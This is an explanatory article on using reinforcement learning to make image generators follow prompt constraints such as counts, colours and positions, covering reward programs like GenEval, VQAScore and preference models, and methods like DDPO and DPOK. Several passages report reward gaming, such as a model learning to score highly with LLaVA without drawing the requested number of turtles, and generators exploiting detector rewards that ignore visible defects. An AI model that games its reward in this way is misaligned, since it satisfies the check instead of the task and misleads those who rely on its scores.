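# Reinforcement learning for image generators and its effect on following prompt constraints

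## Why do image generators break the requirements in a prompt?

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX and DALL-E are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The picture can pass for a photograph and still contradict the prompt. The generator may draw three giraffes instead of four, swap the colours of a red cup and a blue plate, or put a bench on the wrong side of a bear. Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce such errors with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program scores finished pictures and training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like those that scored well.

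Some of these errors persist across many attempts. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model from 2024, to generate 32 pictures for each of 553 short prompts, and checked them with an object detector. None of the 32 pictures for "a cup left of an umbrella" passed. For "a brown orange", the model kept drawing orange-colored fruit.

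### Types of prompt constraint

A prompt constraint is a requirement in the prompt that an image either meets or does not. The prompt "a kitchen with two red chairs" sets several constraints, while "a cosy kitchen" sets hardly any. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (Marioriyad, Soleymani Baghshah and colleagues, 2024) sorts the failures into four types: missing objects, the wrong number of objects, wrong positions when the prompt asks for one thing to the left of another or above it, and failed attribute binding. Attribute binding means giving each object the colour, shape, size or texture that the prompt assigns to it, so an image with the requested colours on the wrong objects still fails. Prompts can also ask for quoted text, which has to match letter for letter, or for the absence of something, as in "a bowl of fruit without bananas".

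Constraints are harder to satisfy in combination. In their survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) give the example of a prompt for exactly three red apples to the left of a vase with no flowers. Suppose a model gets the count, the position and the absence of flowers each right 70% of the time. If the three were independent, it would get all of them right in 0.7³, or about 34%, of its pictures. The survey argues that real models do worse than this, because enforcing one constraint tends to interfere with another.

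GenEval measures how often image generators meet a prompt's requirements, using an object detector to check images made from 553 short prompts. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before any reinforcement learning, scored 0.98 when the prompt named a single object, but 0.50 on counting, 0.52 on attribute binding and 0.24 on position. The counting score is low even though GenEval never asks for more than four objects. Even so, this 2024 model improved on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored 0.35 on counting, 0.06 on attribute binding and 0.04 on position.

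How hard a type of requirement looks depends a lot on the prompts and on who is judging. For *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts meant to provoke errors and had people judge the images. Their counting prompts ask for things like "exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas" on one plate, and none of the five models they tested got any of them right. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 17% on spatial relations and 93% on colour binding, which is far above its GenEval score for attribute binding.

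Newer models meet some kinds of requirement well but still fail at others. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 generators using its own automatic evaluator and found that standard spatial relations had become a strength, while counting several kinds of object and binding unusual attributes remained hard. The difficulty is clearest with large numbers. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports hand counts of the objects in pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The number was right in every picture when the prompt asked for up to three objects, in 71% when it asked for five, and in 12.5% when it asked for ten. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used human counts to test requests for between 12 and 30 objects, and found that Qwen-Image was exact in 21% of pictures and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 4%.

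### Three ways of making an image

A generator first passes the prompt through a text encoder, a network that turns words into vectors. Two common encoders are CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and T5, a language model. The three main kinds of generator differ in what they do next.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the computer takes a captioned photograph and mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into it. The network then predicts that noise from the noisy picture $z_t$, the encoded caption $c$ and the noise level $t$. Training lowers the squared error of the prediction,

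$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2,$$

averaged over many photographs and noise levels. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, with the encoded prompt steering every step. Early versions of Stable Diffusion work this way, on a compressed form of the image that a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

Flow matching, the method behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, trains the network to predict a velocity instead. If $x_0$ is the photograph and $x_1$ is a sample of pure noise, the straight line between them is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the velocity along it is $x_1 - x_0$. The network learns to predict this velocity from a point on the line and the caption, again by minimizing squared error. Generation starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and follows the learned velocity back to $t = 0$ in small steps (40 by default in Stable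 Diffusion 3.5 Medium). The usual procedure adds no randomness during these steps, so the prompt and the starting noise together determine the picture.

An autoregressive generator produces an image much as a language model produces a sentence. A tokenizer converts the image into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The network predicts these tokens one at a time from the prompt and all earlier tokens, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Training raises the probability of the true next token. Marioriyad's group found that LlamaGen, a plain model of this kind from 2024, scored below the similarly sized Stable Diffusion 1.4 on binding, position and number. That result does not hold for all autoregressive models. Janus-Pro-7B, a later one, scores 0.79 on GenEval's position prompts, more than three times the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

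### Why ordinary training leaves the errors in place

All three objectives compare a prediction with a real captioned image, at one noise level or one token at a time. Training never generates a complete image and checks it against the prompt, for example by counting the giraffes. A wrong number of giraffes matters only through its share of the total error, which also includes errors in the grass, sky and fur, and a herd of five looks very similar to a herd of four. When the caption states the number, the objectives therefore favour the right count, but only weakly.

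Image generators learn from captions that often leave out the kinds of details that prompts specify. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, a 2023 paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, lists what captions from the web tend to omit: the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, and any text in the picture. One photograph of a bathtub came with the words "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". The team trained three identical diffusion models on the same images with different captions, and the models that learned from machine-written captions matched their prompts better. The team measured this with CLIP score, which captures the overall similarity of picture and text but is a weak measure of whether the counts are right or each attribute belongs to the right object.

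Vague captions are probably not the only reason image generators get counts wrong. Zhao's group pasted 1 to 50 drawings of objects onto a grey background, so that every caption stated the true number, and trained three generators on between 1,000 and 500,000 of these pictures. The share of exactly correct counts stayed below 23% at every size of training set. The models did learn to approximate the number, which is roughly what one would expect from an objective that rewards resemblance. With 5,000 pictures, the average error of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 17.3 objects to 4.4. The training adjusted only a small add-on to each network, for at most 10,000 steps, so much longer training might do better.

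Weak text encoding is a second documented cause, mostly for attribute binding. In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) examined how CLIP encoded "a green bench and a red car" and found that the vector for "car" drew heavily on "green". T5, another text encoder, mixed up words less often. The group then kept the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fixed and used good example pictures to search directly for better text vectors for each prompt. The colour score, assigned by a question-answering model, rose from 0.36 to 0.75. The image network could evidently draw the right colours on the right objects when the text vectors distinguished those objects.

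*Why Settle for Mid* (2025) suggests that CLIP's weakness also explains position errors, but does not test the idea. A better encoder alone is unlikely to fix them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses T5 alongside CLIP, but Zhang and Liu found that when it draws both objects in a spatial prompt, it arranges them as asked in only 39% of pictures, and in 21% for left and right.

Image generators seem to get counts wrong after encoding the prompt, when they turn the number into a layout. Zhao's group found that in a FLUX model trained on their counted pictures, a given starting noise tended to produce the same number of objects whatever the prompt said. Yue and Vance tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which had no such training, by changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" while keeping the starting noise fixed. The composition stayed the same, but the count rose in some pictures and fell in others,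 even though the encoded prompt represented large numbers in the right order. When they instead hid a faint grid of the right number of objects in the starting noise, people found the requested count in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% from the prompt alone.

Crowding may add to the shortfall. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) models $n$ objects landing at random in $M$ distinguishable regions of a picture, where two objects in the same region merge into one. The expected loss is about $n(n-1)/2M$ objects. With 100 regions, ten objects lose about 0.4 on average and twenty lose about 1.8, so doubling the request roughly quadruples the loss. In tests of nine systems, accuracy dropped steeply as the requested number rose, and prompts that asked for a grid did better than those that asked for a natural scene or a random arrangement. These results fit the model but do not establish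 that merging is the cause, and merging cannot explain pictures with too many objects.

Some researchers go further and blame the network's design. Zhao's group attributes the counting bottleneck to the diffusion architecture itself, and Vatsa and colleagues argue that continuous attention, the mechanism by which these networks combine information, is unsuited to discrete logic. The experiments with better text vectors and planted layouts fit poorly with that view. In both, an existing type of network drew what was asked far more often once it received the information in a usable form. At least part of the problem is that ordinary training does little to make the network connect a number or a relation in the prompt with the arrangement of the picture.

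### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning supplies that reason by scoring the finished picture. Take the prompt "a photo of four giraffes". The generator is the policy, the term for whatever chooses the next action: at each step it turns the current noisy image into a slightly cleaner one, or adds the next token. It draws several complete pictures for the prompt. An object detector counts the giraffes in each, and a formula converts the count into a reward, the number that training tries to raise. Liu and colleagues use

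$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}}.$$

If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a picture with four gets a reward of 1, one with three gets 0.75 and one with six gets 0.5. Each extra giraffe lowers the reward by 0.25, however little of the picture it fills. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make the steps that produced the four-giraffe picture more likely and those that produced the six-giraffe picture less likely, and moves on to other prompts. The method needs only prompts and a way to score the results, not photographs of giraffes.

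The base model is the generator before this training. The giraffe count is a verifiable reward, which applies explicit rules to what a detector or text reader finds in the image. The rules are exact, but the detector can make mistakes. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a purple toy for "a purple bear", the detector labeled it "teddy bear" and marked it wrong. Where no simple rule exists, the reward can come from a reward model, a neural network that scores how well an image matches human preferences or the prompt. PickScore, for instance, learned from people's choices between two images made for the same prompt.

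Most of these methods can also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the generator moves away from the base model. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Without this penalty, a generator may learn to draw exactly four giraffes, but in pictures that are ugly or nearly identical.

A simpler method, best-of-N, uses the same scores without training. The generator draws N images for a prompt, and a person or program keeps the one it rates highest. Each picture takes N times as much computing, and the method works only if at least one of the N images is right. For "a cup left of an umbrella", 32 attempts were not enough.

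## How can software tell whether an image obeys its prompt?

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N both need a program that compares a finished picture with its prompt. GenEval does this with an object detector and a few fixed rules. Some other programs put questions about the picture to a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text as input. Others predict which of two pictures people would prefer.

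### GenEval's checks

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) avoids interpreting free text by building its prompts from templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]". It fills the blanks from short lists: 80 kinds of object, ten colours, the numbers two to four, and four directions. Every prompt therefore comes with a machine-readable list of what the picture must contain. For "a photo of a red bicycle", the list has one entry, with class "bicycle", count 1 and colour red.

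GenEval first runs Mask2Former, a detector trained to recognize these 80 kinds of object on a collection of labelled photographs called COCO. For each object it finds, Mask2Former outputs a class name, a confidence between 0 and 1, a rectangle around the object (the bounding box) and a mask marking the object's pixels. GenEval keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3 and looks for the required classes among them. If the prompt only names one or two objects, the check ends there.

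For counting prompts, the program counts the boxes and requires exactly the number in the prompt. It keeps only detections with confidence above 0.9 for these prompts, because the detector tends to produce extra, low-confidence boxes when a picture contains several objects of one kind. Ghosh and colleagues compared the program's counting verdicts with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased kappa from 0.37 to 0.65.

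To check a colour, the program crops the image to the object's box, paints everything outside the object's mask grey, and passes the result to CLIP. CLIP compares it with a set of descriptions for each of ten colours, such as "a photo of a red bicycle", and the program picks the colour with the closest match. Cropping and masking keep the other object's colour out of view. They raised kappa on attribute-binding prompts from 0.01, at which the colour check was close to useless, to 0.49.

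Positions come from the centres of the boxes. If objects $A$ and $B$ have centres at $x_A$ and $x_B$ and widths $w_A$ and $w_B$, then $B$ counts as right of $A$ when

$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B).$$

If a cup is 100 pixels wide and an umbrella is 300 pixels wide, the cup counts as "left of" the umbrella only when the umbrella's centre is more than 40 pixels to the right of the cup's. The check requires this margin because people do not describe overlapping objects as side by side. The margin affects results for the prompt "a dog right of a tie", for which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium mostly draws a dog wearing a tie. Zhang and Liu report that the detector found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures, but that none passed.

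A picture is correct only if it passes every check for its prompt. The code released by Ghosh and colleagues also records a reason for each failure, such as a missing object or a wrong colour. The GenEval score is the average of the pass rates for six categories of prompt.

Some of the program's errors are predictable. The detector may merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one box, and it does worse on clip art than on photographs. If an object has holes, its mask can include the background colour. The program can also check only the kinds of object in its fixed vocabulary, which includes people but not fingers. On pictures from 2023 and earlier, GenEval's result matched an annotator's judgment 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

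### At least one cup, or exactly one?

Outside the counting category, GenEval's official rule sets no upper limit on the number of objects. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of "a photo of a book and a laptop", which a picture with three books and two laptops would satisfy. Liu and colleagues released a stricter reward with Flow-GRPO, their method for training flow-matching models. It gives a picture the maximum score only if the detector finds exactly the requested number of each object.

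Zhang and Liu applied both rules to the same pictures, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had generated before and after training with Flow-GRPO. The table gives the share that passed.

| Type of prompt | Before, official | Before, strict | After, official | After, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
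| Colours | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Attribute binding | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| All 553 prompts | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The score rises by 0.30 under the official rule and by about 0.40 under the strict rule. The difference arises because only the strict rule penalizes images with extra objects, which training reduced from 13% of the model's output to less than 3%.

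The strict rule is closer to what "a book and a laptop" ordinarily means, but it is also more exposed to detector errors, because a single spurious box can fail a good picture. GenEval uses the 0.9 threshold only for counting prompts, so some surplus objects in other categories may be boxes that a stricter threshold would have removed. A strict score from one paper is not comparable with an official score from another.

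### From pass or fail to a graded reward

Pass-or-fail rewards work poorly for hard prompts. If the generator draws 24 images and all of them fail, they all get the same reward, which gives the algorithm no basis for favoring any of them. Flow-GRPO therefore gives partial credit.

For counts, it uses the formula from the giraffe example, which divides the error by the requested number and subtracts the result from 1. Zhang and Liu note that this reward can fall below zero in the released code. If the prompt asks for two cups and the detector finds five, the reward is $1 - 3/2 = -0.5$, which is lower than the reward of 0 for drawing no cups.

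For quoted text, a text reader transcribes the lettering in the picture, and Liu and colleagues compute

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\ 0\right).$$

Here $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text, and $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If the prompt asks for a sign reading "BAKERY", a sign reading "BAKRY" is one edit away and gets a reward of $1 - 1/6$, or about 0.83. "BANKEY" is two edits away and gets 0.67. Six or more edits get 0. Both misspelled signs break the constraint, so the average reward can be high even when few signs are correct. Zhang and Liu accept only an exact match when they evaluate text.

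When a prompt has several requirements, the picture's score is the average of its credits for each one. The counting formula gives the credit for each requested object, and the credit for each colour requirement is the fraction of the requested objects that have the right colour. For "a red cup and a blue bowl", a picture of a blue cup and a red bowl gets full credit for both objects and none for either colour, so it scores 0.5.

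The credit for position is less even. Zhang and Liu worked out what the code gives for a prompt such as "a cup left of an umbrella":

- one cup and one umbrella, arranged as asked: 1
- one cup and one umbrella in any other arrangement: 0.75
- one of the two objects missing or doubled: 1/3
- two or more counting errors: 0 or less

A second cup thus lowers the reward far more than a cup on the wrong side. The reward also doesn't rise as the cup gets closer to the right position, so a cup slightly too far to the right earns the same 0.75 as one at the far edge. Zhang and Liu point out that if none of the pictures drawn for a prompt has the right arrangement, their rewards can still differ, but the differences only teach the generator to draw each object once, not where to put the objects.

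### Questions about the picture

Detector rules work for prompts that fit the templates. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) criticize GenEval in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* for covering only simple relations between two objects, and for often giving the wrong reward when one object partly hides another. The rules can't check a prompt about a wet dog on a beach, because COCO has no class for wetness.

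One alternative is to turn the prompt into questions about the image. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to write them. From "a photo of three dogs", GPT-3 extracts the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs", and writes two questions about each. For "three", the questions are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the latter with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree. The researchers reviewed 1,000 of the remaining questions and found seven unreasonable. A visual question-answering model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

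TIFA can check whether a dog is wet or dry, what it is doing and what a table is made of. Its accuracy depends, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, on the model that answers the questions, and such models often miscount. Averaging the answers also reduces the effect of each error on the score. If all six questions about the three dogs pass the filter, a picture of four dogs fails two of them and still scores 0.67. In a prompt with ten elements, a wrong count would lower the score by about a tenth.

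VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), uses a single question, "Does this figure show '{text}'?", where {text} is the whole prompt. The score is the probability that a model assigns to "Yes". Because the score is continuous, it can rank two pictures that both fail, which suits reinforcement learning. But a score of 0.4 doesn't show which requirement is missing. *DEPICT* (2026) combines VQAScore's whole-prompt question with separate yes-or-no questions, which a model answers twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt.

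### Preference models and finetuned judges

Preference models such as PickScore usually learn from people's choices through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. The network gives the chosen picture a score $s_w$ and the other a score $s_l$, and the predicted probability of the choice is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}}.$$

Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the choices people made. PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are versions of CLIP trained on such data, and ImageReward builds on BLIP, a similar network. None of them needs a list of requirements, so they work with any prompt. Their drawback, as Ghosh and colleagues noted in 2023, is that one number combines beauty, realism and the match to the prompt. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, an attractive picture of three can outscore a dull picture of four.

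A finetuned judge is a larger vision-language model trained further to score pictures. ORM (outcome reward model) mainly scores how well the picture matches the prompt, which it calculates from the probabilities of particular answer words. UnifiedReward analyses the picture and outputs a numerical score for both quality and match to the prompt.

Tang's group built SpatialScore, a model that scores images only on spatial relations. They had GPT-5 write prompts with several spatial relations and then alter one or more of the relations in each. An image generator drew a picture from each version, and the picture from the altered prompt served as the wrong answer to the original. Human reviewers discarded pairs in which the picture meant to be correct had errors, leaving about 80,000 pairs. Because the same generator made both pictures in a pair, they tend to look equally good, so a network cannot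 learn to tell them apart by visual quality. The group then trained a vision-language model with seven billion parameters on these pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

### A checklist for each prompt

A general vision-language model can also grade pictures without further training. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini both to write the grading criteria and to apply them. For each prompt, o4-mini proposes ten criteria at a time over several rounds, with the aspects to consider in a different order each time. It then picks the ten most important from the combined pool. These may cover object counts, colours, spatial relations, lettering, style and overall quality. o4-mini marks each criterion 1 if the picture fully meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the average, so a picture that meets eight of the ten criteria gets 0.8.

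A developer can read and change such a checklist, which is impossible with a preference score. However, the criteria all carry the same weight, so a wrong number of objects lowers the score by 0.1, as much as a lapse in style does, unless several criteria concern the count.

Feng's group trained four generators with this reward and several others, keeping the rest of each generator's training the same. With Qwen-Image, the checklists raised GenEval's counting score from 0.71 to 0.86 and its position score from 0.78 to 0.83, while HPSv2, the second version of HPS, lowered them to 0.65 and 0.66. The overall GenEval score rose from 0.84 to 0.91 with the checklists and fell to 0.79 with HPSv2.

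Counting did not improve for every generator. The counting score fell from 0.250 to 0.247 for an autoregressive generator based on the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, but rose from 0.46 to 0.61 for a larger one based on Phi3. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to o4-mini miscounting objects that run together, such as overlapping zebras or tangled bicycles. Weak generators produce many pictures of this kind, so the training signal is worst for the weakest models.

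The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. GenEval has 80 counting prompts and normally uses four pictures for each, so the decline amounts to one picture in 320. The lack of any gain still needs explaining, and miscounting by the grader cannot fully explain it. When the researchers left the small generator untrained, drew eight pictures per prompt and kept the four that o4-mini rated highest, the counting score rose to 0.375. The grader's marks evidently contained useful information about counts that training did not use, possibly because the training prompts were captions of general images, in which the count would often be a minor detail or absent.

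The researchers also asked ten annotators to check 1,000 criteria and the marks o4-mini gave for them. The annotators judged 98.1% of the criteria consistent with the prompt and agreed with 94.8% of the marks. The 94.8% is an average across every type of criterion, so agreement on counts could be much lower.

The other objection to a commercial grader is cost. Feng's group had 11,000 training prompts and generated 16 images for each in the autoregressive runs, so one pass through the prompts required 176,000 gradings. Tang and colleagues rejected the leading commercial models as rewards because of their cost.

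### What different rewards overlook

These rewards performed unevenly in two tests. For the first, Tang's group assembled 365 pairs of pictures in which one followed the spatial relations in the prompt and the other broke at least one of them. The second, from *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), used 202 pairs in which one picture was clean and the other had visible defects, such as distorted or duplicated parts. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward gave the better picture the higher score. Guessing would give 50%, and in the second test a tie counts as half. Grounding DINO is an object detector that some researchers use as a reward in place of GenEval's.

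| Reward | Kind | Correct layout | No defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | preference model | 50.9 | – |
| HPS | preference model | 46.3 | 53 |
| ImageReward | preference model | 47.9 | 68 |
| VQAScore | question answering | 60.3 | – |
| UnifiedReward | finetuned judge | 60.5 | 65 |
| ORM | finetuned judge | – | 56 |
| Grounding DINO | object detector | – | 58 |

On layout, the three preference models did no better than chance, so training a generator on one of them would do almost nothing to make it put the cup on the correct side of the umbrella. VQAScore and UnifiedReward were only slightly better. Larger general models did much better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, scored 76.4%, GPT-5 89.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1%. SpatialScore scored highest, at 95.8%, but its lead over Gemini is only about three pairs, and the test pairs came from the same procedure and the same three image generators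 as its training data.

ImageReward was the best of these rewards at spotting defects, though it was useless for layout. Grounding DINO and ORM gave the clean and defective pictures the same score in 143 and 149 of the 202 pairs, respectively. For the prompt "a wooden table and a fabric hat", both gave the full score of 1.0 to each picture. A reward that only checks whether the table and hat are present does not penalize a bent table leg. Generators can exploit that gap in training, so researchers often combine a detector reward with a preference model.

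### Is "verifiable" the right word?

The term "verifiable reward" comes from work on language models, where a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution. Hong and colleagues doubt that the term carries over to image generation, where they say rewards are often "non-verifiable imperfect proxies of human preferences". They include detector-based rewards in this criticism. Programmers do not use the term consistently either. The documentation of verl-omni, a library for this kind of training, lists GenEval and text readers as "external reward models" and contrasts them with rule-based verifiers.

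The doubters have a good case. A program that checks a sum reads the answer directly, whereas GenEval relies on one neural network to find the objects and another to name their colours. Ghosh and colleagues chose the thresholds that best matched human judgement, and raising one of them from 0.3 to 0.9 changed the counting verdicts substantially. Even with a perfect detector, someone would still have to decide whether three books satisfy a request for "a book".

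The defect test is weaker evidence against detectors than it first appears. A badly drawn tennis racket is still one tennis racket, so a detector that gives it full marks for "a photo of a tennis racket" is right about the constraint, even though nobody would want the picture. Hong and colleagues measure rewards against everything people want from an image. Whether a picture contains four giraffes is a narrower question that anyone can check by counting, while an HPS score of 0.29 can't be checked this way. "Verifiable" therefore suits the requirement and the rule that tests it, but it overstates the reliability of the number that reaches the training algorithm, which depends on how accurately the detector identifies what is in the picture.

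## How was reinforcement learning first applied to diffusion models?

A reward scores a finished picture, but training has to change the many small steps that produced it. Policy-gradient methods, which researchers also use to train language models, do this by making high-scoring outputs more probable, so they need to compute how probable an output is. They can compute this for a language model because it gives every word a probability. But a diffusion model can reach the same picture from noise along countless paths, and the picture's probability is a sum over all of them that nobody can compute.

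Two papers published in May 2023, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues), both used the probability of each denoising step because the probability of the finished picture is hard to compute.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Many diffusion samplers add a little fresh noise at every step. The network predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler draws that image from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around the mean:

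$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image with $t$ steps to go, $c$ is the prompt and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The size of the fresh noise, $\sigma_t$, follows a fixed schedule, and $I$ means the noise is independent for each number in the image. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability of a step is $-\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta\|^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$, which takes one run of the network to compute.

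Denoising then fits the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning:

- The state is what the network receives: the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current image $x_t$.
- The action is the next image, $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy is the Gaussian above, which gives the probability of each action in each state.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, when a program scores the finished picture $x_0$ and returns $r(x_0, c)$.

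Training tries to raise $J$, the average reward over all prompts and pictures. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images the current model generates. At each step, the gradient of the log-probability points towards weights that would bring the predicted mean closer to the image the sampler drew. The reward scales this gradient. Only the reward's value enters the formula, so any program can supply it, including one that counts the giraffes in an image.

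In practice, training weights each picture by its reward minus the average reward for its prompt. If the average for "a photo of four giraffes" is 0.75, a picture with a reward of 1 has a weight of +0.25, and the update makes every step that produced it more likely. A picture with a reward of 0.5 has a weight of −0.25, and the update makes its steps less likely. All the steps of a picture get the same weight, whether they settled the layout or sharpened the fur, so the signal from a single picture is very noisy and training has to average over many pictures.

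The formula also depends on the fresh noise. Without it, each step has only one possible outcome, so there is no probability to adjust. Flow-matching models normally generate pictures without fresh noise, a problem that Flow-GRPO addressed in 2025.

Black and colleagues credit the derivation to an earlier 2023 paper by Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee. In that paper, the reward came from a network trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, so it did not depend on prompts.

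### DDPO and DPOK

Black's group called their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). Each round generates 256 pictures, scores them and updates the network four times. After the first update, the pictures come from a slightly outdated model, so DDPO weights each denoising step's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the picture. Once that ratio has moved more than 0.0001 away from 1 in the direction that would increase the reward, the step stops contributing. This rule, called clipping, comes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and prevents one batch of pictures from changing the model too much.

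To improve prompt following, the group trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 135 prompts that combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. The sample pictures in the paper match their prompts much better after training, and some of the improvement extends to "taking an exam", an activity outside the training set. The pictures also look more like cartoons after training, although the prompts didn't ask for that style. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the paper plots the average reward but doesn't report what share of pictures were correct.

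One prompt in the set, "a dolphin riding a bike", had a success rate of zero before training. Black and colleagues note that training on this prompt alone would probably have failed because there were no successes to reinforce. It improved because what the model learned from the other prompts carried over. Training worked less well on prompts that specified a number of animals, such as "six turtles", where the model learned to get high scores from LLaVA without drawing the right number.

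Fan's group tested individual requirements more directly. They trained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each of four prompts, with ImageReward as the reward. The prompts asked for a green rabbit, a cat and a dog together, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. Each model trained on 20,000 of its own pictures. Eight people compared the results with those of models finetuned on a fixed set of scored pictures, and on average preferred the reinforcement-learning models for both prompt match and image quality. This is good evidence that the algorithm works but weak evidence about counting, because a model trained only on four wolves can succeed by drawing more wolves whatever the prompt says.

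DPOK also introduced the KL penalty to this kind of training. The divergence between the two models' finished pictures is as hard to compute as their probabilities, so Fan and colleagues penalize an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at each step. When both models use the same noise schedule, each term is simply a squared distance between their predicted means:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \mu_{\text{base}}(x_t, c, t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

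Without the penalty, the model trained with DPOK drew green rabbits with oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. Black and colleagues used no penalty and instead stopped training by hand before the pictures deteriorated. They also trained a single DDPO model on all four DPOK prompts and reported higher scores than DPOK's, though with different training settings. However, a separate measure of visual quality had begun to fall for the four wolves prompt within 25,000 scored pictures. This suggests that DDPO needed someone to monitor the pictures when it was trained without the penalty.

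Fan's group then trained on larger sets of prompts. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with 104 captions from COCO, and from 0.13 to 0.58 with 183 prompts from the DrawBench test set. These scores are weak evidence of whether the pictures met specific requirements, because ImageReward was also the training reward and later did no better than chance at recognizing correct layouts.

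### Training on millions of prompts

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the method would work beyond a few hundred prompts. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, a study led from Pinterest, they trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts from real users, with ImageReward as the reward. People preferred the trained model's pictures to the base model's 80.3% of the time.

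A separate run targeted composition. Zhang and colleagues took 450 kinds of object and joined them in pairs with "and", "next to", "near", "on side of" or "beside", which gave over a million prompts such as "an apple next to an avocado". An object detector called UniDet looked for both objects, and the reward was its average confidence:

$$r = \frac{d(\text{apple}) + d(\text{avocado})}{2}.$$

If the detector is 90% confident of the apple and 10% confident of the avocado, the reward is 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of apples or their position. An apple and an avocado at opposite edges of the picture get the same reward as a pair that touch, provided the detector recognizes them equally well.

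On new prompts, the average detection score rose from 0.094 to 0.221 for objects from the training set and about as much, from 0.102 to 0.231, for objects held out of training. The model had therefore become better at drawing two recognizable objects in one picture, not just at drawing pairs it had memorized, which addresses the problem of missing objects. The scores are still low, and because UniDet supplied both the reward and the test, some of the gain could reflect pictures that suit UniDet.

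In a comparison across several test sets, training on ImageReward, which reflects human preference, raised the detection score only from 0.098 to 0.114, while training on the composition reward raised it to 0.226. Training on both rewards and a third for skin tone diversity raised it to 0.182.

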